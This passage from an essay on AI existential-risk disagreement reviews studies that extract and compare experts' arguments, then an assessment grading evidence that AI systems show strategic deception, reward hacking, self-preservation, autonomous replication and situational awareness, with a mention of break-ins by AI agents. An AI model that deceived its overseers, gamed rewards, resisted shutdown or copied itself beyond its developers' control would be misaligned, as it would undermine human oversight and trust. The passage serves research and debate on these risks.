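An adversarial collaboration takes months and needs the consent of both sides. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for points of disagreement in existing public statements. They used language models to extract each guest's arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists. The models numbered the premises and labelled each one as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgment.

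One of their examples compares Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligent AI is as impossible as perpetual motion. LeCun's premises include the claims that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that a personal AI assistant could block manipulation by a hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy's include the claims that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, and that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

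The models found seven points of conflict between LeCun and Yampolskiy, but four of these would disappear if the two agreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Two other disputes were independent of that one: whether a large population of well-behaved AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to an unrecoverable disaster. Their dispute isn't about values, since both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

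The models then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. Claims about causes made up 40% of the basic disagreements and forecasts another 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. This pattern agrees with the 2023 study. Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average against 5.47), which fits the sceptics' complaint about long arguments, but the difference is too small for the length of the chain to explain much.

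For most conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated, on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the extracted arguments seem faithful to the transcripts. But the assumption of coherence could hide smell-test objections. If a guest simply finds the idea of a rogue AI ridiculous, the models may attribute to him coherent premises that he never held, and refuting those premises will not answer his objection.

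Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, do similar work by hand for three arguments that critics have made mostly in the press. One, the *distraction argument*, becomes two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
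2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.

Once the argument is in this form, its gaps are easier to see. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. More investment might pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is only about the effects of talking about extinction. Like most of Cegłowski's outside arguments, it could be true whether or not AI will kill everyone.

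Critics rarely separate these objections. Swoboda and colleagues quote an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and complained that the idea takes attention from more important things. The first remark is a smell test, the second denies a premise and the third is the distraction argument. Evidence about how AI systems acquire their goals would bear directly on the second remark but would not affect the third.

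### What experts found implausible

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each of 111 AI researchers and engineers one of four short texts and asked what they found most implausible or problematic about it. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI.

One respondent wrote that the text "smells strongly" of Ray Kurzweil's thinking. This sounds like a smell test, but the respondent also named the faulty step, the assumption that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons will be as intelligent as a person. Another complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A third said that trends can't be used to predict the future, and pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking for ever, they would end up smaller than the smallest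 physically meaningful length.

The third objection is right that trends do not continue for ever, but it is otherwise too sweeping. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended current trends did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The objection is stronger against a forecast for 2100 than against one for three years ahead.

Reading the texts hardly changed anyone's views. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. Only 21% of respondents knew much about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and those who knew less about it were somewhat more likely to think the risks overstated. The causation might run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The 2023 collaboration also counts against the suggestion,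 at least for its own participants, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and remained sceptical. (Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and he asked about beliefs again straight after the reading, so he couldn't detect slower changes.)

### Grading plausibility by the quality of the evidence

The sceptics of 2023 wanted demonstrations, and researchers have since published many experiments on the behaviour of AI systems. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) list eight properties that would help an AI escape its developers' control, and assess the quality of 19 studies of them. Three members of the team judged each study separately, with the majority deciding, on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside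 the laboratory.

A study that clearly fails any of these tests counts as "speculative". One that mostly receives cautions makes the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its result. One that mostly passes makes the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

| Property | Grade |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
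| Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and carrying a wrong goal into new situations | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |
| Situational awareness, or a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running | Weakly implausible |

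Autonomous replication is part of the crux that promised to do most to bring the two sides together in 2023, and on this reckoning neither side can yet claim it. The studies cover AI systems available up to mid-2025, so they don't include the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The grades also depend on the graders. Under stricter scoring, situational awareness becomes "highly implausible", and under more generous scoring it could become "weakly plausible". (Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI.)

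Uuk and colleagues insist that a grade is not a probability. "Weakly plausible" means that some evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations. Two claims with the same grade could have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, so multiplying grades can't give the probability of the whole scenario. In the brain-copy argument, a grader might call premise 3 "speculative" because nobody has scanned a whole human brain in enough detail. The audience would learn from this that the speaker's 0.6 is based more on judgment than on experiment, but the grade wouldn't show that 0.6 is wrong.

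The grades may also be limited by what researchers can safely test. No study did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and perhaps none responsibly could for the most dangerous properties, since the most realistic test of whether an AI can escape and copy itself is to let it try. If a grade would be low whether or not the danger is real, a low grade is little evidence of safety. Sceptics who wait for a convincing demonstration have the same problem, and it would help if they said which safe experiment they would accept instead.

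People who write scenarios for planners also debate what makes a future plausible. Arnim Wiek and colleagues, in "Plausibility Indications in Future Scenarios" (2013), proposed looking for evidence that each part of a scenario could occur, for example that something similar has happened before, is happening elsewhere or has worked in a trial. Uuk and colleagues also go through a scenario part by part without assigning probabilities, but they ask how well each experiment was done rather than whether there is a precedent. Each smaller brain that scientists map provides some precedent for the scanning in premise 3, but there is no precedent for an economy full of copied workers.

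Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin compared the two standards in "Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning" (2014). Planners often prefer plausibility because they want to prepare for several different futures and don't need to know which is most likely. A government reviewing its employment law could reasonably ask for a plausible account of brain copies. But if participants judge plausibility by what they find easy to believe, they are applying the smell test again and may reject the futures that would have taught them most.
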